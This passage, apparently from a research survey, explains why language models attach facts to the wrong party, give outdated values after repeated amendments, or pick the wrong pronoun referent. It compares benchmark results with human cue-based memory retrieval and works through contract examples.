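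That is an inference, since these experiments did not test contracts. The risk is probably greatest when two objects take the same parties and verbs in opposite combinations, as here. If the clause mentioned only the van, a model could answer "Who must insure it?" from the words "Vega shall insure", without using anything stored at "van". Real clauses also tend to have longer objects, such as "the van and all equipment supplied with it", which give the model more tokens to spread the facts across.

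Drafters can compress duties further with "respectively", as in "Vega and Ortiz shall insure the van and the trailer, respectively." The reader then has to match two lists by order. Cui, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *What does the Failure to Reason with "Respectively" in Zero/Few-Shot Settings*, tested this matching on older, much smaller models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, a premise could be that two people died in two places, respectively.

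The models accepted at least 98% of the correct pairings, but when a statement gave one person the other's place of death, they recognised the contradiction only 32% to 78% of the time. Without the word "respectively", the range was 14% to 59%. They mostly accepted any combination of a person and a place from the premise. Training on a few examples fixed much of the problem when "respectively" was present, but the models needed more examples without it.

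## Confusion between similar parties and what human sentence processing predicts

"The bank that the insurer sued paid the fine" mentions two companies, and either could plausibly have paid. A reader can mistakenly conclude that the insurer did. This is less likely with "the bank that you sued", because "you" has less in common with "the bank".

Psycholinguists use a theory of memory called cue-based retrieval to explain why people confuse similar parties. Attention heads find earlier tokens in a similar way, so the theory might also predict which parties a language model will confuse.

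### How a verb finds its subject

People can keep only one to three items at the centre of their attention. By the time a reader reaches "paid", "the bank" may no longer be among them, in which case the reader has to retrieve it from memory. The verb provides cues for this, such as "subject of the main clause" and "something that can pay". Memory compares these cues with the features of all the stored nouns at once and returns the best match. "The insurer" competes with "the bank" as a partial match, because it can pay but is the subject of a different verb.

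Lewis and Vasishth (2005), in *An Activation-Based Model of Sentence Processing as Skilled Memory Retrieval*, put this theory into equations. They used ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking that gives each item in memory an activation. The reader retrieves the item with the highest activation, and a higher activation also makes retrieval faster. The activation of item i is:

A_i = B_i + Σ_j W_j S_ji

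B_i is the item's base activation, which rises each time the reader uses the item and then decays. W_j is the weight of cue j, and S_ji is the strength of the link between that cue and the item. The weights add up to 1, so two cues get 0.5 each.

A cue is less useful when it fits many items. The "fan" of a cue is the number of items that match it, and it weakens the cue's link to each of them:

S_ji = S − ln(fan_j)

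Lewis and Vasishth set the maximum strength S to 1.5. The time to retrieve an item, in seconds, is 0.14 × e^(−A_i).

Suppose the reader last processed each noun one second ago, which makes B equal to 0. If "the bank" is the only noun that matches either cue, its activation is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5. If "the insurer" also matches "something that can pay", that cue has a fan of 2 and its strength falls to 1.5 − 0.69 = 0.81. The activation of "the bank" is then 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 1.15. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table:

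| Competing nouns | Activation of "the bank" | Activation of each competitor | Time to retrieve "the bank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None that match | 1.50 | 0 | 31 ms |
| One that matches one cue | 1.15 | 0.40 | 44 ms |
| Two that match the same cue | 0.95 | 0.20 | 54 ms |
| One that matches both cues | 0.81 | 0.81 | 62 ms |

"The bank" has the highest activation in every row but the last, so without random noise the reader would retrieve it more slowly but still correctly. Errors occur when noise raises the wrong noun's activation above that of "the bank", which can happen when the gap between them is small. One partial match halves the gap from 1.50 to 0.75. A second partial match leaves it at 0.75 but adds another noun that could be retrieved by mistake. Lewis and Vasishth set the noise to zero in five of their six sets of simulations, so those results concern delays and not errors.

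### Attraction errors and similar nouns

People sometimes say "The key to the cabinets are rusty", making the verb agree with "cabinets" instead of "key". Linguists call this agreement attraction, and "cabinets" is the attractor. Readers slow down less at the wrong verb here than in "The key to the cabinet are rusty", and they are more likely to accept the sentence.

Turk and Neu (2026), in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, explain how cue-based retrieval accounts for this. The verb "are" needs a plural subject, but the subject "key" is singular and the plural "cabinets" isn't the subject, so each matches only partly. Readers occasionally retrieve "cabinets", which agrees with the verb, and miss the mistake.

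Meaning can mislead readers in the same way. Laurinavichyute (2020), in *Similarity-based Interference and Faulty Encoding Accounts of Sentence Processing*, tested sentences such as "The drawer with the knife apparently cuts", which is grammatical but implausible because drawers don't cut. People were more likely to accept this sentence than "The drawer with the handle apparently cuts", presumably because they sometimes retrieved "knife" as the subject. This mistake is closer to a binding error than a wrong "are" is, because it links an action to the wrong noun.

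A third kind of test asks directly who did what. Amouyal and colleagues reused sentences from a 2001 experiment, such as "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain". An easier version has "you" in place of "the barber". People answered questions such as "Did the barber climb the mountain?" correctly only 37% of the time on the harder version. Guessing would give 50%, but the researchers marked answers that took more than five seconds as wrong, so time pressure may explain part of the low score.

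### Second attempts and faulty storage

Similar nouns could also slow readers down without slowing individual retrievals. In McElree's direct-access model, each retrieval takes the same time on average, but similar nouns make the first attempt more likely to fail. Readers sometimes notice the failure and try again, which adds time.

If the first attempt to retrieve a noun succeeds with probability θ and readers repair a failure with probability r, they retrieve the right noun with probability θ + (1 − θ)r. For example, if θ is 0.7 and r is 0.5, they are right 85% of the time, and 18% of those correct answers need a second attempt. If a similar noun lowers θ to 0.6, they are right 80% of the time, and 25% of the correct answers need a second attempt. Average reading time therefore rises even though no single retrieval takes longer.

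Both models predict slower reading and more errors, so Nicenboim and Vasishth (2017), in *Models of retrieval in sentence comprehension*, compared the times for right and wrong answers. In two experiments, 183 people read German sentences such as one about a philanthropist who had greeted a director's assistant. Participants read the verb "had" more slowly when all three nouns were singular than when the assistants and directors were plural.

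Reading times were also longer when people went on to answer correctly. This favours the direct-access model, in which some correct answers come from a slow second attempt at retrieval. In the activation model, people should usually retrieve the right noun faster than a wrong one. But the activation model fitted the data equally well once the researchers allowed wrong retrievals to be noisier than right ones, so the experiments do not show which model is correct.

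Faulty-encoding accounts place the error earlier, when the reader stores the subject. In one version, the plural feature of "cabinets" spreads to the whole phrase "the key to the cabinets", so the reader stores the phrase as plural and later retrieves the right subject with the wrong number. Like cue-based retrieval, this predicts that readers will find "The key to the cabinets are" more acceptable than they should.

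Laurinavichyute looked for sentences for which the two accounts predict different results. The effect of "knife" supports retrieval, because a misplaced plural cannot explain why a drawer seems able to cut. Grammatical sentences supported the other account, in which readers sometimes store the subject as plural. In "The admirer of the plays apparently thinks the show was a big success", storing the admirer as plural should slow readers down at the singular "thinks". If the problem is retrieval, "play" should slow them more than "plays", because it matches the singular verb.

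In three experiments, readers were slower after the plural noun, as faulty encoding predicts. But the delay disappeared when harder practice sentences encouraged deeper reading, which faulty encoding does not predict. Laurinavichyute suggests that a simpler system, distracted by any plural, might explain the results better.

Russian allowed a more direct test of storage, because some of its reflexives (words like "himself") show gender and others do not. When two nouns had the same gender, readers were slower at reflexives that did not show gender, although in one of two experiments this held only for the most accurate readers. Because these reflexives provide no gender cue, the shared gender must have caused difficulty while readers were storing the nouns or holding them in memory.

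### A network with one retrieval per word

Cue-based theories allow only one or two retrievals per word, but the smallest GPT-2 model has 144 attention heads, which would amount to 144 retrievals per word. Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, therefore built a small recurrent network with a single attention head. They trained 15 copies on about 100 million words of Wikipedia and also trained some of them to label each word's grammatical role.

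At the verb, they measured how the head divided its attention between the subject and the other noun:

relative attention = attention to the subject / (attention to the subject + attention to the other noun)

If the head gives "drawer" a weight of 0.12 and "handle" a weight of 0.08, relative attention is 0.6. A lower value means the head favours the subject less.

Relative attention was lower for "The drawer with the handles really open" and "The drawer with the knife really cuts" than for the same sentences with "handle" as the second noun. When the verb was wrong in both number and meaning, as in "The drawer with the knives really cut", number attraction and meaning attraction added up, as they do in people. No one had specified which features the network should use as cues, so it must have learned them from its training.

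The head's attention did not match people's judgments exactly. Without an attractor, people correctly rejected the verb 75% to 90% of the time, but relative attention was only 0.53 to 0.56. The head spread its attention over many earlier words and blended them, whereas in the theory people retrieve a single item. Number attractors also affected relative attention more than meaning attractors did, but people showed no such difference.

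In GPT-2, one attention head showed attraction to the wrong noun based only on number, and another based only on meaning. A single head's attention therefore poorly predicts which noun the whole model will use.

### Attraction in four languages

Turk and Neu measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word. Unlikely words have high surprisal, and people tend to read them more slowly. If a plural attractor lowers the surprisal of a wrong plural verb, the model shows attraction.

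People completing phrases such as "The statue in the elf's gardens" make more agreement errors when the plural noun is "gardens" than when it is "elves'". This may depend on syncretism, where two grammatical forms look the same. "Gardens" looks the same as a subject or an object, but "elves'" can only be a possessive.

The researchers used small models of the GPT-2 type, one for each language. The table shows how much a plural attractor changed the surprisal of a wrong plural verb:

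| Language | With an ambiguous form | With an unambiguous form | Effect of ambiguity on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.01 | −0.54 | More errors |
| German | −0.60 | −0.66 | More errors |
| Russian | −0.54 | −0.04 | More errors |
| Turkish | −0.59 | −0.69 | No clear effect |

The English result clearly matches the human result. Turk and Neu also count German as a match, but in German the attractor had almost the same effect with both forms. The Turkish figures match the human result but are very uncertain.

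Similar word forms can confuse people without confusing language models, even small ones. In Russian, the singular form of "party" in "room for the party" looks like a plural subject, while the plural in "room for parties" does not. People make more errors after the singular, but the models treated the two forms almost alike, perhaps because they relied more on the rest of the sentence to work out the number.

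### Accuracy on seven sentence structures

The test by Amouyal and colleagues covered seven structures, including the nested sentences and the sentence about the chef discussed earlier. The table compares people with Qwen3-8B without reasoning and GPT-5 at low and high reasoning effort:

| Sentence | People | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5, low | GPT-5, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods | 13% | 28% | 32% | 87% |
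| The complex houses married soldiers | 19% | 42% | 45% | 81% |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored | 28% | 56% | 83% | 82% |
| The policeman saw the lights were off | 30% | 33% | 45% | 92% |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat | 32% | 66% | 98% | 98% |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain | 37% | 77% | 100% | 99% |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime | 42% | 38% | 65% | 94% |

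The sentences about the deer, the complex, the policeman and the chef are garden-path sentences, which lead the reader to a wrong first interpretation. At low effort, GPT-5 did much worse on these than on the sentence with two similar nouns. Amouyal and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models have a larger working memory than people, which helps with similar or nested nouns but not with giving up a wrong interpretation.

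To measure interference, one has to compare the sentence about the barber with the easier version about "you":

| Model | Similar nouns | "You" version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 51% | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 87% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 82% | 90% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5 | 100% | 100% |

The weakest model was close to guessing on both versions, and the strongest made no mistakes on either. Only the models in between showed the human pattern. The test had just 24 pairs of sentences, each with one competing noun. A perfect score shows that a model can keep two people like the banker and the barber apart, but not that it would do the same for twenty similar companies in a loan agreement.

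### How far the comparison holds

An attention head's query vector works like a set of cues, and its key vectors work like the features of stored items. The head compares its query with all the keys at once. Its attention weights sum to 1, so a second matching token takes weight away from the first, much as a second matching noun lowers the target's activation.

But a head can learn to make a partial match almost harmless. If the right token scores 4 and a partial match scores 3, raising e to each score and dividing by the total gives them 73% and 27% of the attention. If training makes all the scores four times as large, they get 98% and 2%. Lewis and Vasishth keep S fixed, so their model can't sharpen the difference in this way. Such sharpening could help explain why strong models do so well on the banker and the barber, although nobody has shown that it does.

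Lewis and Vasishth's theory also holds that people keep no explicit record of word order, which would explain why doubly nested sentences are so hard. Language models do use order of mention, along with paired words and direct pointers. Two companies with similar descriptions can still differ in all of these, so a model may have ways to tell them apart that, according to the theory, people lack.

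*If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (2025) found evidence that readers retrieve from two kinds of memory, one for word sequences and one for sentence structure. An ordinary transformer attends only to tokens, so people may remember structure that it does not store separately.

An ordinary transformer can also read every earlier token intact, no matter how far back it is. In *Beyond Static and Linear*, Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small models whose attention weakened with distance or with the content of the words in between. The models with content-based weakening predicted human reading times best in five of six training setups, as cue-based retrieval would suggest, but none of the weakened models predicted them significantly better than ordinary attention did.

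Even when a model's average results look human, the cause may be different. *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (2026) tested models that simulated listeners. Without a memory limit, the models were too accurate and showed almost no interference. Deleting stored statements at random gave some models an interference effect as large as people's, but these models still made mistakes on different items than people did. Most models forgot what they had been told, whereas people misremembered it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model named in these comparisons, almost never accepted a false statement.

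Similarity can still lower models' accuracy, depending on the task. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) compared low- and high-similarity distractors in open models. With high-similarity distractors, accuracy fell from 52% to 21% on analogies and from 88% to 80% on mathematics, but rose from 94% to 98% on a task that tested the use of context.

None of the surprisal results shows that a model is wrong about who did what. In Turk and Neu's English test, a wrong plural verb raised surprisal by about 5.4, and a plural attractor reduced that increase by about 1.7. The model still assigned the wrong verb a much lower probability than the right one. Even if the attractor had removed the whole increase, the model might still have correctly linked "rusty" to the key and only failed to favor "is" over "are". Testing this requires asking the model what is rusty.

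A model's surprisal can also be inconsistent with its answers. *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) used stories in which, for example, a mechanic kicks a metal chair, walks past a wooden desk and later regrets kicking "the metal furniture". People find the chair harder to retrieve from memory when the other object is also a typical piece of furniture.

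Zhang and colleagues varied how typical both objects were. None of the five open models they tested produced surprisal values that showed the full pattern expected from people. Llama-3.1-8B's answers did show the pattern, although few of them were correct. With only 19 stories, the researchers did not run statistical tests, so the result is tentative.

### Telling a storage failure from a retrieval failure

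Suppose a model reads that Vega must insure the van and Ortiz must repair it, then answers that Ortiz must insure it. The model may have linked the duties to the wrong parties when it stored them. Or it may have stored them correctly and retrieved the wrong one when asked. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) compares the second case to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, where the memory is intact but the person cannot retrieve it.

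Accuracy, attention and surprisal do not separate these two cases. In an ordinary language model, however, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vectors for a passage are identical whatever question follows it. Researchers can therefore test for the difference by changing only the question while keeping what the model has stored exactly the same, which is impossible with people.

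If a passage gives Ortiz and Vega different duties, researchers could ask a model what Ortiz must do, who must repair the van, and what the party that isn't Vega must do. If the model gives the wrong pairing every time, it probably stored the duties incorrectly. If it is reliably right on one form of the question, it must have stored enough to answer, and the lookup failed on the others. The test needs many passages to rule out lucky guesses.

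Patching would give stronger evidence. These are the results one would expect in the clearest cases:

| Change | If storage failed | If retrieval failed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the vectors for the parties and duties with correctly bound ones | The answer becomes correct | The answer stays wrong |
| Keep those vectors, but correct the lookup signal at the end of the question | The answer stays wrong | The answer becomes correct |

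The lookup signal has to come from a layer before the model fetches the duty, because a later vector might already contain the answer, which would correct the output in both cases.

A probe would be less conclusive, because it might find the right duty in a vector that the model does not use for its answer. Letting the model reason first does not separate the cases. If it writes "Ortiz must repair the van" before answering, it can then read from those new tokens, which could make up for either kind of failure.

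Some errors may involve both similar tags and an imprecise lookup. If Vega's and Ortiz's tags are different but very close together, a precise lookup could still find the right duty, while a blurred one would not. Either moving the tags apart or sharpening the lookup might then correct the answer.

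## Old facts that interfere with new ones

A model can confuse two companies because they are alike. It can also confuse two versions of one company's duty, because an amended contract often still contains the words that no longer apply. Suppose Ortiz's duty to service the van changes three times:

> Agreement: Ortiz must service the van every 12 months. Vega must inspect it every 24 months.
> First amendment: Ortiz must service the van every 9 months.
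> Second amendment: Ortiz must service the van every 6 months.
> Third amendment: Ortiz must service the van every 3 months.

A model that has to say who must service the van, and how often, could go wrong in different ways:

| Answer | Error |
|---|---|
| Ortiz, every 3 months | None |
| Ortiz, every 6 months | Right party, outdated fact |
| Ortiz, every 24 months | Vega's interval given to Ortiz |
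| Vega, every 3 months | Ortiz's duty given to Vega |

Checking only that a fact belongs to the right party would not catch "every 6 months" as an error, because the second amendment did give Ortiz that duty. Matching tags may not prevent the error either. If all four intervals have tags that match Ortiz's, the model also has to identify which came last.

The two kinds of error overlap when an amendment transfers a duty from one party to another. If a fourth amendment gave the servicing to Lund, the answer "Ortiz" would be outdated and would also name the wrong party.

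### Proactive interference in people

Psychologists study this problem with pairs of words. Participants might first learn that "table" goes with "river" and later that it goes with "candle". When they try to recall "candle", the memory of "river" interferes. This is proactive interference, in which earlier information disrupts recall of the later information that replaces it. It resembles similarity-based interference because both words match the same cue, "table". In retroactive interference, the new pair disrupts recall of the old one.

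People with a larger working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information during a task, resist proactive interference better. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which people's recall stopped getting much worse after a certain number of old pairs. The usual explanation is that people unlink a cue from its old partner before storing the new one. People can also discard information to some extent when told to.

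### Accuracy falls as updates accumulate

Wang and Sun built a test called PI-LLM to see whether language models can do the same. The model reads a stream of updates to as many as 46 keys, such as "visual art" and "landform", in shuffled order. The value for "visual art" might change from Braque to Pollock, then to Basquiat, then to seascape. After 3 to 400 updates per key, the model has to give the last value for each key.

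The tests covered 35 models available by May 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Accuracy declined more slowly in larger models. The size of a model's context window, the longest text it can accept, did not predict how well the model resisted interference.

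Wang and Sun found that most errors were earlier values of the right key. With few updates, models tended to give a value from just before the last one. With more updates, their wrong answers shifted towards the first values, and they increasingly invented values or left keys out.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test and classified 9,753 errors from 54 models:

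| Answer | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| An earlier value of the right key | 56.1% |
| No value | 42.5% |
| Another key's value | 0.7% |
| A nearly correct value | 0.7% |
| A value that was not in the text | 0.2% |

Old values were about 80 times as common as values from another key, but this ratio probably understates the risk of swaps between parties. A model could rule out most swaps between keys from the meaning of the words, since Basquiat cannot be a landform. It could not rule out a swap between Vega and Ortiz this way, because either could plausibly have to service a van.

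Telling models to ignore the old values hardly helped. When Wang and Sun inserted an instruction to forget all previous updates to a key, accuracy rose by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and GPT-4.1 mini did worse. Errors clustered on the values just before the instruction. Asking models to first identify the relevant part of the text didn't help either, even though they could correctly say that the answer was at the end.

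The researchers got better results by inserting a fake exchange partway through the stream, with a question about the current values, an invented reply from the assistant and the start of a new task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates as it normally did with 30 to 45. However, this seems to work by making the model ignore everything before the exchange, which would be risky with a contract whose unamended clauses still apply.

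### Length or interference?

More updates also make a text longer, so length could explain the fall in accuracy. Wang and Sun tested this by keeping 46 keys in the text and varying how many they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was right nearly 100% of the time when asked about two keys and less than 5% of the time when asked about all 46. Neither length nor the number of old values per key can explain that difference, because both stayed the same.

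Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, separated the two more directly. They changed the value of one variable repeatedly and used unrelated lines to control the length of the text. Qwen2.5-7B was almost always right when the variable had no old values. With old values, its accuracy depended on both their number and the length:

| Old values | 20 lines | 40 lines | 80 lines |
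|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 85% | 70% |
| 8 | 51% | 45% | 38% |

In this test, length did little harm by itself but made interference worse. Of Qwen's 333 errors, including those with four old values, 331 were old values of the right variable. The values were numbers, so their meaning gave no clue to which variable they belonged to. This test is therefore better evidence than the one with art and landforms for the claim that repeated updates mainly cause outdated answers rather than swaps.

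The mix of errors depends on the task. Guo and colleagues also examined three existing benchmarks. On one where models track the contents of boxes, 25.9% of errors exactly matched an earlier state, compared with 1.4% on one that asks questions about long stories. On the third, where models trace chains of variables, 99.5% of failures included a value from the wrong chain.

Repeating an old value near the question can also cause errors. In one set of dialogues about preferences, a user's message explicitly described an old choice as no longer current. Moving only this message closer to the question raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B answered with the old choice from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o did not give the old choice in either version. Even an accurate recital of previous terms near the end of a contract might therefore mislead a weaker model.

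### Why each old version adds to the risk

Guo and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model that has one layer and copies a value with a probability equal to the attention it receives. Suppose there are k old values and each has an attention score that is Δ lower than the current value's. The probability of copying the current value is then:

P(current) = 1 / (1 + k · e^(−Δ))

With Δ set to 2, an invented figure, the results are:

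| Old versions | Chance of giving the current one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 8 | 48% |
| 64 | 10% |

The current value's score is the same in every row. In the servicing example, which has three old versions, "every 3 months" would be by far the most likely single answer, but the model would still give an outdated interval 29% of the time. A model could avoid this by increasing the gap in scores as old versions accumulate.

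Evidence from real models partly supports this account. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of attention on old values was 19 percentage points higher when the model answered with an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. In both models, a probe could usually still read the current value after a wrong answer, though less well than after a correct one.

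Some of these errors develop as the model reads text after the update, so an old answer does not always mean that the model failed to register the new value. Guo and colleagues asked Pythia-160M, a very small model, the same question at different points in a conversation. In 39 of 121 conversations that ended in an old answer, the model already favoured the old value immediately after the update. In the other 82, it began to favour the old value only after reading further text.

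### Results on newer models

Simple updates no longer cause much trouble for the best reasoning models. Guo and colleagues gave several models 36 records in which one item had 256 old values and asked for the current one:

| Model | Current value | Old value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with one sentence of reasoning | 4 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 0 |

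Chattaraj and Raj reached a less favourable conclusion about reasoning models. They gave 39 models the same streams and asked for either the first or the last value of each of the 46 keys. Every model did better on the first values, whereas people in comparable experiments usually find older pairs harder to recall. On a combined score for the last values, with a maximum of about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 got 170, GPT-5 99, o3 76 and o1 22.

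The two studies' results probably differ because one asked for a single value and the other for 46 at once. The lowest scores may also reflect trouble producing the answers, in addition to interference. A model would score 22 if it got everything right with three values per key and nothing right with ten or more. Interference alone may not explain such an abrupt collapse in o1, which recalled the first values perfectly even with 300 per key.

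Small models can act on an outdated fact even when it has changed only once. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) used prompts that gave a file's lock status and then reversed it once. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, it followed the outdated status in 17 pairs of prompts and the current one in 4. When it reasoned first, it followed the outdated status in 4 pairs and the current one in 37.

The leading models of 2026 often fail when the current state takes many steps to work out. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels or software files among 16 slots, then asked what was in one slot. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 was right in 18, and was cut off before answering in another 9. Both models were right in all 40 cases when the prompt simply listed the final contents.

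Guo and colleagues classify these failures as errors in using updates. All 13 of Opus's wrong answers named a previous occupant of the slot, but with only 16 items and so many moves, almost any wrong answer would probably do the same. The result is clearer evidence that long calculations are hard for these models than that old facts interfere with new ones.

In a smaller test, some operations in the log applied only if a later line confirmed them, which is closer to a contract whose amendments take effect only once a lender consents. Opus 4.8 answered 12 of 17 such cases correctly, compared with 16 of 17 when each line's effect was stated directly. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance.

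The models did much better on decisions that depended on changing requirements. Guo and colleagues wrote 24 booking and scheduling scenarios in which specific rules overrode general ones and later messages withdrew some earlier changes. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each chose the best action in 88 to 95 of the 96 prompts that included the full history. The remaining responses were missing, cut off or in the wrong format, and none was a readable decision based on an old requirement.

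### The Stroop test measures a different conflict

In June 2026, news reports described a similar-looking collapse on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of mismatched colour words, such as "red" printed in blue. The reports were based on *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025), which is older than they suggest. It first appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and later in the journal PNAS Nexus.

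The main experiments used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*, GPT-4o named 91% of mismatched colours correctly in lists of 5 words, 22% in lists of 20 and 15% in lists of 40. Claude got 76% right with 20 words and 24% with 40. A smaller follow-up in September 2025 found only slight improvements in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, although GPT-5 could solve the task perfectly by writing and running code.

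Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, reports lower accuracy on 40-word lists, with 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude. These figures may come from lists that mixed matching and mismatched words, since PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* reports that accuracy on the mismatched words in such lists fell to nearly zero.

In the Stroop task, the instruction to name a word's colour conflicts with a strong habit of reading the word. The word and its colour are both current facts about the same item, so a model can fail without attaching a fact to the wrong item or using an outdated one. Accuracy was also nearly perfect when strings of the letter X replaced the words. The models could therefore keep track of which colour was where in a list, which is the part of the task closest to binding.

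## Pronouns, shared names and the wrong target

A model can store every duty correctly, find the latest version and still give the wrong answer because it has misread which party a word refers to. Contracts and letters rarely repeat a party's full name. Vega may appear as "the lessor", "the company" or "it", and two pages later "the company" may mean Ortiz. The model has to link each mention to an entity before it can attach anything to that entity.

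A mistake at this step affects every answer that depends on it. Suppose a lease gives eight duties to "the lessee", which is Ortiz. A model that takes "the lessee" to mean Vega gets all eight wrong, whereas an error in looking up one duty affects only that duty. The mistake about the lessee is also harder to notice because the eight wrong answers are consistent with one another. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can end up with the wrong entity in a multi-step task. In error propagation, the agent picks the wrong entity at the first step and keeps it, while in binding drift it starts with the right entity and later switches to another.

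### One dog or two

Before linking a mention to an entity, a model has to decide whether the mention introduces a new entity. "John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too" introduces two dogs, so "The dog is very cute" is an odd continuation, though it would be natural if only John owned a dog. In *LIEDER*, Zhu and Frank (2024) checked whether models give the continuation a higher probability when there is only one dog. They used 16 sets of sentences and tested five models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and two older OpenAI models.

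All seven models did nearly perfectly when the alternative was that nobody owned a dog. They also preferred "The dogs are very cute" after a context with two dogs. But only Llama-3-70B did better than chance when the comparison was between John alone owning a dog and each person owning one. Human ratings went in the correct direction in 75% of the sets, so this judgment is not easy for people either.

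Accuracy rose when Zhu and Frank changed the second mention to "a different dog". The models had probably failed to register the second dog as a separate animal, since this hint should not have helped if they had only lacked the knowledge that "the dog" requires a single dog. A contract under which Vega will hire a surveyor and Ortiz will hire a surveyor has the same form, and a model that merged the two surveyors would assign one surveyor's duties to the other. If the result carries over to contracts, "its own surveyor" would be safer wording, though newer models may not need the hint.

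### Reusing the right pronoun

In terms of cue-based retrieval, a pronoun such as "she" supplies only a few cues, and several people in a text may match them. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) tested the reverse task, in which the model is given the person and must choose the pronoun. Its dataset, RUFF, first introduces a person with a pronoun, such as an accountant who had eaten a big meal, "so her stomach was full". The model then has to fill the gap in "The accountant was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns" with "his", "her", "their" or "xyr", a form of the newer gender-neutral pronoun "xe". Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

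Between the two sentences, the researchers could add up to five more about someone else with a different pronoun, such as a taxpayer who needed coffee because "their day had started very early". Two people who each did 600 of these tasks got 99.8% right.

The study covered 37 versions of models from 2024 or earlier, with up to 70 billion parameters. Without distractors, all the models in the main comparison scored above chance, and the best reached 95% accuracy. The models were most accurate with "he", less accurate with "she", and least accurate with "they" and "xe". Adding one distractor sentence lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average.

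After the first distractor, the results depended on the type of model. Decoder-only models, which read from left to right as nearly all chat models do, got steadily worse with each additional distractor. Llama-2-70B was right 37% of the time with five. Encoder-only models such as BERT, which can use the words on both sides of the gap, did worst with one distractor and partly recovered as more were added. MosaicBERT, an encoder-only model with only 137 million parameters, was still right 87% of the time with five distractors.

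Most wrong answers either repeated the taxpayer's "their", which is a binding error, or used the pronoun the model would have chosen for an accountant without any context. Where the two could be told apart, they accounted for 74% to 93% of errors. In decoder-only models, the share of errors that repeated the distractor's pronoun rose with each added sentence and levelled off just below 85%.

RUFF is also a lenient test. The correct pronoun is always the first one in the passage, so a model that always repeated the first pronoun would answer every item correctly.

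German should make the task easier still, because nouns and articles show gender. In a sentence about "die Tierärztin", a female vet, a model can choose "sie" (she) without having read the introduction. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) found that seven models did this almost perfectly when the text mentioned nobody else. Adding distractors, sentences about other people, still lowered accuracy sharply. With one distractor, 72% of Llama-3.3-70B's errors repeated the distractor's pronoun, and with five, 84% did. A pronoun from another person's sentence can therefore override a cue in the sentence the model is completing. Here, though, accuracy did not differ significantly between "he" and "she", which averaged 67% and 63%.

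A wrong pronoun does not prove the model has confused the two people. It might write "their charges" and still answer correctly that the charges were the accountant's. But anyone who reads that sentence later, including the model, may take "their" to refer to the taxpayer.

### Binding competes with recency and stereotype

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of pronoun errors inside ten open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In one of their passages, a technician goes by "they" and a customer by "she". When the model has to supply a pronoun for the technician, it will answer "they" if it uses the binding from the introduction, "she" if it copies the most recent pronoun, and "he" if it relies on a stereotype of technicians.

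In six of the models, the researchers searched for the part of the vector that carried each signal and swapped it between passages. Swapping any one of the three could change the answer, so all three signals were present at once. The researchers then combined the signals in one formula, as *Mixing Mechanisms* had done for lists. The formula scored from 0.92 to nearly 1 across all ten models, where 1 is a perfect match.

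Removing the binding term often made no difference, and in OLMo-2-13B it raised the score from 0.95 to 0.98. Removing recency and stereotype together usually lowered the score most, from 0.92 to 0.70 in Qwen2.5-7B. Trinley and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on recency and stereotype and that binding contributes little.

That conclusion is stronger than the scores support. The formula still reached at least 0.86 in nine of the ten models with only the binding term left, so the measure barely separates the three. The parts of the vector that carried binding and stereotype also overlapped, so it is hard to credit one over the other.

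Disabling attention heads gave clearer results, though on only 50 examples per test. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling 29 heads that retrieve the pronoun together with the occupation cut accuracy from 88% to 30%. In a second test, disabling one head that copies surface forms raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. A model can only improve this way if it already has the right pronoun available, so these errors look more like failures to retrieve the pronoun than failures to store it.

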